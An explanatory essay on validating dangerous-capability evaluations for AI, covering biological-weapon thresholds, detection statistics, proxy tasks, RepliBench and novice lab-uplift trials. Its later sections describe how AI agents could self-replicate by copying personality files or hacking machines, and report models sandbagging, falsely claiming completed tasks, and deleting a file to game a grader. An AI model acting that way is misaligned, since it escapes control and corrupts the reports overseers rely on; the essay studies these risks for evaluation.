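# Validating Tests for Dangerous AI Capabilities That No Model Yet Has: Proxy Tasks, Graded Hints and Leaked Test Data

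## Testing for an ability that no model has

A dangerous capability evaluation tests an AI system for an ability, such as designing a new pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer networks, that would let the system or someone using it cause severe harm. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. The results inform decisions about safeguards, about who gets access, and sometimes about whether to release the model.

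Current models already have some of these abilities. As far as anyone can tell, they lack others, and evaluators want tests ready before any model acquires those abilities. Such a test is hard to validate because every model fails it while none has the ability, and a test that could never detect the ability would produce the same record of failures.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

The AI developer Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026, when it released a new model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

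Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic uses to assess its strongest models. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain known kinds of weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic effect. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to get through the whole process of designing and deploying a novel agent, in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic has conservatively treated several recent models as past CB-1, but judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

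The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the phage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model persistently showed poor judgement. For example, it cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

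Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and thought it unlikely that this modest improvement had pushed the model past the threshold. But he expects that one day a model will improve suddenly and sharply, or someone will find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He also wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold.

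Reaching a verdict requires both a score and a rule that turns the score into "has the capability" or "does not". Together they make up a *detector*. If the rule is a matter of judgement after the fact, outsiders cannot tell how much higher the score would have to be to change the verdict. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that with a single final threshold, every missing piece of evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". It proposes a series of earlier warning levels, with the margins for escalation fixed beforehand, so that partial evidence triggers a response and anyone who wants to hold back has to justify it.

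Anthropic has conceded a version of the worry about advance warning. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework under which it makes these judgements, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the level of ability that triggers a warning in a test and the level that is dangerous. According to the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It thought the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, a condition that a step change would violate.

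### Why ordinary validation is unavailable

A hospital laboratory validates a new blood test on two groups of people, one in which an established method has confirmed the disease and one in which it has ruled the disease out. A detector's *sensitivity* is the probability that it fires when the thing it looks for is present. If the blood test is positive for 90 of 100 people with the disease, its sensitivity is about 0.9. If it is also positive for 5 of 100 people without the disease, its *false alarm* rate is about 5%.

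For an ability like CB-2, every model that evaluators can test belongs in the healthy group, so they can estimate the false-alarm rate but have no direct way to estimate sensitivity. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the test works. A detector with a broken grader, run on twenty present models, returns twenty correct negatives, the same as a perfect detector would. Even the placement of these models in the healthy group is an inference from earlier tests with the same problem. Once some model does have the ability, evaluators can fill in the missing group, but by then the first such model has already gone through the test.

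Another obstacle is that evaluators often cannot run the *target task*, meaning the dangerous task itself or the closest version that anyone can test safely. No laboratory will ask a model to help build and release a new pathogen to see if it works. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safer or easier tasks whose results serve as evidence about the target. Anthropic used several for Mythos 5.1. In one, PhD-level biologists paired with specialists in using language models had 16 hours to devise a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Another was an RNA design challenge that compared the model's results with the scores of 57 skilled human participants. In a third, the model had to predict how well novel viral shells would package their contents.

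Anthropic also had experts work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights that a world-leading expert might have. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert. That is reassuring, but it leaves the raters untested on a model that deserves a 4, so it is not known whether they would recognise one and be willing to give it that rating.

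### Four explanations of a zero score

Suppose a model attempts a task a hundred times and never succeeds, or never earns a passing rating. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the evaluators failed to draw it out. The task or its grading may be broken, so that no answer could have scored. Or the task and grading may work as designed but measure something other than the ability in question. The score is zero in all four cases, so evaluators need further evidence to tell them apart.

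When a model scores low, there is good reason to suspect poor *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. In the same October 2024 entry of its log, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of substantially underrating its models was low. Refusals can also lower scores. A model with safety training may decline a question about virology that it could have answered, and Anthropic found that red teaming and several automated tests of Mythos 5.1 were prone to this problem. It took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

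A tight budget can hide an ability too. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment that broadly agreed with Anthropic's verdict on that model, singled out the RNA design challenge. Human participants had two to three hours for it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would cost about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1. The reviewers put the wage of a comparable human researcher at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They could not say whether this changed the result. To find out, evaluators could give the model several times the budget and see whether its score keeps climbing. If the score stays flat despite a large increase, this form of under-elicitation is less likely, but others remain possible,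 including the model deliberately holding back.

A broken task is easier to rule out, at least in principle. Evaluators can submit a *reference solution*, which they know to be correct, and see whether the grader accepts it. If the grader rejects it, none of the zeros it has given can be trusted. Evaluators can also give the task to a person or model that already has the ability (a positive control), using exactly the tools and interface that the tested model had. This shows whether the fault may lie in the tools or interface. In the exercise on Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz, teams ran into significant operational problems that Anthropic attributed in part to product features and tool use, not necessarily to the model. Open-ended work is harder to check in this way because it has no answer key. Two of the three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 found its help comparable to that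 of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Ratings that far apart make it hard to tell what the assessment is measuring.

To check for the last possibility, a mismatch between task and ability, evaluators have to look outside the test, at whether success on the task goes along with the dangerous ability in subjects where they can observe both. The crop-defence exercise shows why this evidence matters. The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist ones, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the firm that ran the exercise that generalists with the model had largely overcome the gap in expertise. Taken alone, that result looks close to the "substitute for scarce expertise" in the definition of CB-2. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short,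 because specialists kept an edge in spotting technical nuances and because other exercises had exposed weaknesses. The result is more worrying if crop defence closely matches weapons design, but the exercise itself cannot show how close the match is.

The definition of the ability can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the novel-weapons danger in terms of moderately resourced groups, including expert-backed teams, that create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company called this an "inherently uncertain threat model" and rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. It revised the threshold in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the new wording covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, and worried that this leaves out other routes to the same weapons.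 A task may fit the new definition better or worse than the old one, so evidence of how well it fitted the old one does not automatically carry over.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability comes mostly from ruling out other explanations for its failure, but the pattern of failure also helps. If a model handles nearly every step of a long task and keeps failing at the same one, for reasons that experts can name, a missing skill is a better explanation than a faulty grader. Anthropic's argument about CB-2 takes this form. Anthropic named four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and errors that take expertise to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no improvement on several of them.

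This is stronger evidence than a score of zero alone, but the red teamers had mostly used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic noted that the problems they reported, including overoptimistic plans and guessed figures, might be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model, though it had seen some of the same problems there too. Removing the refusals fixed one source of underperformance but may have introduced another, so part of the disqualifying weakness may come from the version tested, which would be another failure of elicitation.

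Tests can also overstate a model's ability. If test questions or their solutions get into training data (contamination), a later model can score well without having the ability.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Chance is the one part of the problem that has an exact treatment. Let p be the probability that a model succeeds on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a large p this is tiny, so a long run of failures makes a large p implausible. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

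p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures out of ten leave a bound of 26%. A hundred bring it down to about 3%, and it takes 299 to push it below 1%. (A handy approximation for larger runs is 3 divided by n.)

These bounds are looser than they may sound. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet someone who lets it try 50 times has a 78% chance of at least one success. If that person can recognise a success, the low rate offers little protection.

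Human-run exercises give much weaker evidence because experts are scarce. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the exercises on which the verdict mostly depended. If each expert counts as one independent trial, which is a generous assumption, nine negative opinions leave a 95% upper bound of 28% on the rate of positive opinions, and three leave a bound of 63%.

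The number of attempts needed depends on the claim they must support. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold p₀, the highest tolerable success rate, and starts by assuming that the model's true rate is at or above it. The evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if the model succeeds too few times to be consistent with that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. If p₀ is 1%, a hundred straight failures are not enough, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce them 37% of the time.

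The test also has a *power*, the probability that it passes a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% threshold. It has about a 74% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts, and so passing. In the remaining quarter of cases, the model succeeds at least once, and the evaluator can't conclude anything without running more attempts.

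Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version. After each attempt, the evaluator compares how well the results so far fit a safe rate and an unsafe one, and stops once one fits clearly better. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average. They also correct for testing many capabilities together. An evaluator who checks ten abilities at the 5% level has ten chances to clear a model wrongly, and the simplest correction divides the 5% by ten. For a threshold of 1%, that raises the required run of failures from 299 to 528 for each ability. They applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

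The 3% bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that any success would have been counted. A hundred attempts at one puzzle bound the success rate on that puzzle, with that prompt and grader, but are much weaker evidence about the wider ability. If the grader rejects correct answers, the formula still gives 3%, but this bounds only how often the model can satisfy the faulty grader.

### Sensitivity at each level of danger

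Sensitivity can vary with the severity of the danger, since evaluators may have good tests for moderately harmful abilities and almost none for the worst. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale, y, from mild to severe, and describe a set of tests by a function r(y), the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. An AI system's true level, y_t, is unobserved. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detected danger. They assume that tests aimed above the true level detect nothing, so there are no false alarms and any error in the estimate is an underestimate.

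From these assumptions they derive the probability that the estimate is no higher than a given level y:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to y_t

The larger the detection rate summed over all levels between y and the true level, the smaller the chance that every test in that range missed. The probability of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold y* is then 1 − F(y*).

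Suppose the rate r is constant at 1 per unit of danger. A system half a unit past the threshold then sets off the alarm with probability 39%, and one two units past it with probability 86%. At a rate of 0.2, the second figure drops to 33%. On a long scale, the estimate falls short of the true level by 1/r on average, which is one unit in the first case and five in the second. When a system has only just reached the threshold, the distance between the threshold and its true level is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero. The model therefore implies some lag between crossing and alarm. Earlier warning requires tests set below the threshold and a rule for acting on their results.

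Bova and colleagues use simulations to show that testing can underestimate danger by a growing margin and take longer to reveal that a threshold has been crossed. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how abilities will develop and to competition between developers. They recommend dividing effort between tests for the most severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier, because neglecting the first kind leaves the delay in detection with no upper limit.

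The single scale is a simplification, and the evidence on CB-2 doesn't fit it well. Mythos 5.2 seems strong at searching literature but weak at judging what matters in it, so it is not obvious where it belongs on the scale. A larger difficulty is estimating the sensitivity r(y), which the model of Bova and colleagues takes as an input and cannot supply. They accept that it is hard to judge how well different levels are tested in such a young field, and that F usually can't be estimated accurately.

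### What a negative result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the interpretation of a negative result depends on the detector's unknown sensitivity, s. Suppose that before a test, an evaluator puts the probability that a model has the capability at 10%. The detector never gives a false alarm, and the result is negative. Either the model lacks the capability (probability 0.9), or it has the capability and the detector missed it (probability 0.1 × (1 − s)). The probability that the model has the capability despite the negative result is the second quantity divided by the sum of both.

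With a sensitivity of 0.9 this comes to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 0.3 it is 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7.2%. So a good detector cuts the worry by a factor of nine and a poor one barely moves it, although both have printed the same word. Starting from a higher prior, as one might after a large jump in general ability, makes the gap more serious:

| Sensitivity of the detector | After a negative, from a prior of 10% | After a negative, from a prior of 50% |
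|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| 0 (a dead detector) | 10% | 50% |

The false-alarm rate has little effect on the value of a negative result. If the detector fired wrongly 10% of the time, the 1.1% would become 1.2% and the 7.2% would become 8.0%. The miss rate has a large effect, but evaluators cannot measure it on present models, as they can the false-alarm rate.

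Rerunning a weak detector helps only if a new run can catch a capable model that earlier runs missed. If each run had an independent 30% chance of catching a capable model, ten negatives in a row would lower the probability that the model is capable from the 10% prior to about 0.3%. But suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the detector works and always catches a capable model, and a 70% chance that a flaw in the task makes it miss every capable model. Then the first negative lowers the probability to 7.2%, and further negatives leave it there, because any flaw affects every run.

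Three of the four explanations for a score of zero (a poor prompt, a faulty grader and a badly chosen task) can cause the same error on every attempt. A developer with enough computing power can run enough trials to shrink the sampling error almost to nothing and still not learn whether the test's sensitivity is 0.9 or 0.3. To estimate sensitivity, evaluators need cases in which success is possible and would be recognisable. They can look for such cases in proxy tasks, in graded hints that bring a hard task within reach of present models, in people and models that already have an ability, and in what later models turn out to do.

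## Proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous one

A proxy task can be an easier version of the target task, a component the target requires, or a present-day problem that seems to have the same cause as a future one. Passing or failing means something different for each type.

### What each kind of proxy can show

An easier version keeps the target task but removes an obstacle. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a biology test in which a model has to work out which DNA fragments make up a virus and retrieve them from an online database. In the easier variant, the evaluators supply the database keys. A model that fails with the keys would also fail without them, because the keys only make the task easier. A pass shows only that the model can do the rest of the task.

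A series of easier versions can also show how far a model is from the target. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, calls this distance a "margin of safety". Better prompting or tools are less likely to enable a model to carry out a real attack without human help after release if the hardest hacking exercise it can complete is far easier than such an attack.

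Failing an easier version of a dangerous task shows that a model can't do the dangerous task only if that version is easier in every respect, and making a task safe can make it harder. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that some evaluators cut off internet access for safety, although real attackers usually have it. A model that would have looked up a missing step may then fail the supposedly easier version even though it could do the dangerous task.

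A component is something required for the target task. Under the same conditions, a model's success rate on the target can't be higher than its success rate on any component, so a model that always fails one component always fails the target. Passing the component tests is much weaker evidence about the target than failing one. If a model succeeds at each of 20 components 90% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it gets through all 20 only 12% of the time. It may do worse when it has to combine them into one operation, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

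*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which concerns AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, proposes drawing the components as a graph, with lines between abilities that depend on each other. Evaluators then turn each task result into a probability and combine the probabilities into an estimate for the whole. If the tasks are so hard that every probability is zero, the paper suggests breaking them into smaller steps. If the graph is missing a line or a route, the combined estimate will be wrong even if every task works perfectly.

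A structural proxy, a term proposed in 2026, is a problem in present systems that seems to come from the same process as a problem expected later. One candidate is the adversarial attack. Someone alters a photograph almost imperceptibly and an image classifier mislabels it, because the classifier didn't learn quite what its trainers wanted. The values of a much more advanced system might fail to carry over to new situations for the same reason. Another candidate is unfaithful reasoning, where the explanation a model writes doesn't match the process that produced its answer. This could stand in for the difficulty of getting a far more knowledgeable system to report what it knows.

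Researchers would use such problems mainly to test fixes and training methods, and the results cannot show that a particular model lacks a dangerous ability. If nobody can fix the present form of a problem, that is a reason to doubt that anyone will fix the later form. A successful fix would be encouraging but less conclusive, because it might not work on more capable systems, and those systems may have problems with no present counterpart. Both inferences depend on the case that the present and later forms share a cause, which is usually an informal argument.

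### The ruling-out argument

Easier versions and components both support the same argument:

1. Any system able to do the target task can do the proxy task.
2. This model cannot do the proxy task, even with strong elicitation.
3. Therefore, this model cannot do the target task.

The logic is valid, so any error must be in the premises. *Safety Cases* calls this an inability argument and lists what a developer would have to show. Specialists must have listed the strategies that could lead to disaster and designed proxies that every one of them depends on. The model must fail the proxies even after further training on human demonstrations, and there must be reason to think such training would have brought the ability out. The model must also remain incapable while people use and modify it. Finally, the specialists must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who will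 use the model, and as the model itself.

An example in the same paper shows how easily the first premise can fail. The danger is an AI system that survives on the internet, copies itself and makes a profit. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A system that fails to open an account could still earn money in many other ways, so its failure rules out very little.

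Replication is a more serious test of the premise. Suppose evaluators assume that a model must steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before it can replicate. A large model's weights may take up a terabyte, and developers guard them. The model fails every test of stealing weights, so the evaluators conclude that it cannot replicate.

The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how AI agents could spread without stealing weights. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for agents that rely on a language model running elsewhere. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one such agent from another. An agent that copies those files to a rented server and starts the software creates a second agent with the same personality and aims, without touching any weights. Stealing weights is therefore not a necessary step if the target is "agents that spread and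 are hard to shut down", though it still is if the target is "a model that escapes its developer's control". The essay rates the spread of such agents as a lesser danger, closer to a computer virus. So whether the first premise holds can depend on how evaluators word the target.

Money to buy computing power may not be a necessary component of self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied themselves across a test network by breaking into vulnerable machines.

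If a model can reach the dangerous capability by an unforeseen route that doesn't require the proxy skill, the proxy test is less sensitive. Evaluators can estimate the loss by guessing the inputs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model capable of the target task lacks the proxy skill, and that elicitation misses the skill in 10% of the models that have it. The test's sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If evaluators put the probability of the dangerous capability at 10% before the test, a negative result lowers it to 3.0%. Perfect elicitation would lower it only to 2.2%, because prompting can't reveal a skill the model lacks.

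A model can also cause a false alarm by passing the proxy in an unforeseen way. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which a system had to output the same content as a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. They recommend that evaluators list every output that would pass and check that none is easier to produce than the intended solution. Evaluators can do this because they built the test and control its grader, but nobody can list all the ways to cause a real catastrophe.

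### The premises that usually go unstated

Evaluators normally report the second premise in detail, because it consists of the scores. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that the rest of the case is usually implicit. They list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed its tests: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm, that success on the proxies is necessary for success on the dangerous tasks, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

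Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Experts in a field can learn what human attackers would try, although well-resourced states make this difficult. For a system acting on its own, they don't see how anyone could currently justify the second and third assumptions, and they think the first would be much harder to defend. Such a system might find a weakness that no human has noticed and exploit it without using the skills the test measures.

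Developers make further assumptions when they use tests to predict what future models will do. They look for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they find it. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the precursor appears early enough for developers to act. Basic programming very probably comes before writing complicated code with a hidden back door. For most pairs of abilities the order is less clear, and both may arrive together if they have a common cause. Developers also need to track everything that makes models more capable, including data, algorithms and computing power, and they need forecasts with a good track record. Barnett and Thiergart note that no such track record exists and that there may not be enough generations of models to build one.

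They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) goes part of the way toward this for hacking. It links a model of the risk to proxy tasks, and those tasks to evaluations. A developer using the template would explain why the evaluation is good enough evidence that the AI model cannot do the proxy task.

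Under Barnett and Thiergart's strict standard for proxies, a system that fails the proxy must be unable to do the dangerous task. A proxy that one capable system in twenty would fail doesn't meet this standard, but it would still be very useful, because failing it would lower a 10% prior that a system is capable to about 0.6%. But evaluators have no capable systems to test, so they can't tell such a proxy from one that half of all capable systems would fail.

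### RepliBench, a test of components

Autonomous replication is also the subject of one of the most thorough attempts to test a danger by its components. To build AISI's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, researchers adapted fault tree analysis, a method in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the events that could have produced it. They started from an AI agent that copies itself across the internet and kept dividing the problem until they reached abilities they could test. The result was 20 families of tasks under four headings:

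- **Obtaining weights.** In one family, the agent has to copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- **Replicating onto computing hardware.** The agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the evaluators check whether a copy can do the same.
- **Obtaining resources.** Tasks include signing up with a cloud provider, persuading people to hand over money, and producing a selfie and a matching fake identity card to get past an identity check.
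- **Persistence.** One task is to build a command-and-control system for a network of machines to a given specification.

Everything ran inside a sealed environment. Where possible, the evaluators simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors, along with the emails and text messages that confirm a new account. They also simulated the people the agent tried to persuade.

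AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9 of them. These scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is generous, because a model that succeeds on about 7% of independent attempts at a single task would reach 50%. Every model failed the identity check completely.

AISI claims that a model that cannot do these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, given how the researchers broke down the problem. It doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. An agent outside the laboratory would have to do everything in sequence, against real defences, without being noticed. Failure at any necessary step would stop it, so passing a task removes only one reason to think it would fail.

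But a failure rules out replication only if the failed step is necessary. In a fault tree, some branches require all their parts and others require only one. The identity check blocks access to ordinary banking, but the same models were good at handling cryptocurrency, so failing the check closes only one way of paying for computers. Evaluators therefore need a failure at a step that every route shares, such as getting a copy to run somewhere, or failures on every alternative. Even then, the conclusion may not last. AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the tests.

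Some of the failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, stopped early, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Some identified the environment as a simulation and then refused to continue. Simulating the task made the test safe, but it also gave capable models a reason to fail that would be absent in the real task.

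Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. In December 2025, AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. But the argument for ruling out replication relies on models failing some of the components, so it weakens as they pass more of them. High scores on RepliBench cannot show that models can replicate either, so a different test is needed to establish whether they can.

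### Written biology tests and laboratory work

Many biology evaluations are written tests. The reasoning is that a model needs to know a lot of biology to coach a novice through making a virus, so a model that does badly on them is probably not much of a danger. But models no longer do badly on these tests. AISI reports that models outscored PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions in 2024, and that the best models now score almost 90% higher than experts on questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

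Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether such ability translates into practical help. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked independently in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

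The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of the kind laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

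The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety, and that researchers should test whether an effect lies within limits fixed in advance. Their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about is a fivefold increase in what people can do. Hong and colleagues' interval still excludes an increase that large, at least for these tasks, these novices and the models of mid-2025.

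Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them (P = 0.059). The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues devised a pooled analysis. It estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

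Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' strong written scores didn't lead to more success. Experts write the benchmark questions and know how to phrase them, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The participants may also have got less out of the models than a skilled user would. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

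AISI found a much larger effect on written protocols. In its study, non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used leading models instead of the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scoring, and the results support the link between a high score and a workable protocol. They don't show that the person who obtained the protocol could carry it out, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that many could not. AISI says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. However, the heavier users may have been more persistent to begin with.

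These findings weaken the case for treating a pass on a written test as proof of danger, but they mostly don't affect the argument that a fail rules danger out. That argument has a gap in biology, because a model might be able to talk someone through growing cells without knowing the obscure facts that experts like to put in difficult exams.

### The dispute over easy and hard tests

Because a pass proves so little, evaluators tend to respond by building a harder test. When models did well on biology questions, critics objected that anyone could have looked up the answers. Evaluators then wrote questions that a search engine could not answer, and models did well on those too. Critics next said that real work depends on adapting protocols and fixing failed experiments, and later that it depends on manual skill. Each objection was reasonable, but if this continues, models may pass every existing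 test before anyone has agreed that a pass would justify a step as serious as delaying a release.

One response is to ask first what result would convince a sceptic. A candidate is a randomised trial in which novices with a modest budget buy their own equipment and try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor. Developers and governments would agree beforehand what to do if the AI group succeeded.

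Those who defend easier tests reply that they give developers more time to prepare. An easier test gives a warning earlier, usually costs less, and can show progress while models still score zero on a harder one. Gekker and colleagues recommend including some tests below the danger threshold for this purpose. A developer whose model passes an easier test need not stop the release, but should have the harder test ready by the time the model might pass it, or be prepared to pause until the test is ready.

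The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest anyone has publicly come to the ideal hard test, though it left out buying the materials and setting up the laboratory. Such a test makes a poor first alarm because it is slow. Two new models came out during the trial, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. The trial also shows how hard it is to choose a threshold in advance. A rule that raised the alarm when 5% of novices succeeded with AI would have done so here, even though more of the people without AI succeeded.

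Defenders of easier tests tend to overlook that the amount of warning these tests give is unknown. It depends on how quickly models progress from the easy task to the dangerous one, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a method for predicting this. The warning is also of little use if no one has decided how to respond. The earlier proposal for a series of warning levels, each with a planned response, would address that problem but would not show how much time remains.

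### Validating a proxy by measured similarity

Evaluators mostly rely on expert judgement to decide whether a proxy is close enough to its target. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure the closeness instead. Researchers would rate every task on the same set of features. The example in the paper has 18, including complexity, the biology knowledge required, the tools needed and how easily others could detect the activity. The similarity between a proxy p and a target t is then

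S = w·(v_p ⊙ v_t) / (|w·v_p| × |w·v_t|)

Here v_p and v_t are the two lists of ratings, w is a list of weights for how much each feature matters in the field, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists feature by feature.

Researchers would next collect many pairs of proxies and targets and measure the uplift on each task, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. A proxy would count as valid if uplift on it correlated with uplift on the target at 0.25 or more. From these results they would fit a curve for the probability that a proxy of a given similarity is valid:

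P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In the worked example, the proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is to plan how to acquire biological materials that could be used harmfully. Vaccaro and colleagues give this pair a similarity of 0.78, which, with β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, yields an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. They chose these values for illustration, and the values are not plausible because similarity would have little effect on the estimated probability. A proxy with a similarity of 0 would still have a 68% chance of being valid, compared with 91% for a proxy with a similarity of 1.

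The formula also needs correcting, because doubling all the weights halves the similarity even though the tasks haven't changed. The two tasks in the example have a similarity of 0.06 if every weight is 1, but 1.08 if every weight is 1/18. The standard cosine measure, which the formula resembles, doesn't have this problem and gives 0.90 whenever the weights are equal.

Vaccaro and colleagues present the framework as a starting point and expect experiments to change the details. Two difficulties would remain even then. First, the procedure requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody can safely do, so researchers would have to fit the curve on pairs of harmless tasks and assume that it also holds for dangerous ones. Second, the proxy and the target in the worked example differ most in the four features that describe risk, such as how far the harm could spread. A proxy has to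 differ from its target in those respects to be safe.

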